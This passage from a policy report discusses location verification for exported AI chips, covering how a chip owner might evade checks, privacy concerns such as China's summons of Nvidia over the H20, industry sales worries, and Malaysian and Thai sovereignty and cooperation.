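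Such an owner can disconnect the chip from the internet, but a chip that stops responding draws attention. He can leave a relay in Malaysia to pass the questions on to China, but the extra distance adds a detectable delay. His best attack is to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from another machine. That takes expensive laboratory work, which he has to repeat for each chip if every chip has its own key. A flaw in the software could make the attack much cheaper, and a country with China's resources would look for one. Location checks should therefore stop ordinary brokers more reliably than a determined state.

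### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

Buyers have reason to worry that a chip reporting its location might also transmit other data. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. A location check needs to reveal only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, not the work the chip is doing. Outside experts could confirm this if the manufacturer published the code. A defence ministry or a bank might still refuse to connect its machines, and inspections would suit those sites better.

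Lost sales are the industry's main concern. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip provisions would harm the American AI chip industry and that Congress should leave them out of the defence bill. Some buyers in neutral countries may turn to Chinese accelerators because they dislike tracking or fear that Washington will one day cut them off. But the November rule already requires licences for sales to the five hubs, which is a larger obstacle than a location check. If verification made officials confident enough to approve licences quickly, it could increase lawful sales there.

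The costs to the hubs are easier to see. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh in November that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stopped while lenders waited for Washington, and YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. Uncertainty about a scandal and a coming rule caused those losses before any inspector had visited. A predictable system of registers and checks would probably cost an honest operator less than another week of such losses.

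Sovereignty is a more serious objection, because none of these measures works well in a hub whose government opposes it. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips there. His government already requires a permit for American accelerators leaving the country, which is consistent with that position, but it may resist if Washington tries to use the chip rules to limit Malaysia's wider business with China.

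Hub governments are more likely to cooperate when smuggling breaks their own laws and they get something in return. Malaysia's permit rule meets the first condition, and its request for a list of importers suggests what it would like in return. The United States could provide that list with little effort. Thailand's deputy commerce minister has said the country does not want to be a transshipment hub for these goods and will examine data centres more closely. So far, Washington has done more to threaten the hubs than to give their customs officers the names and serial numbers they would need.
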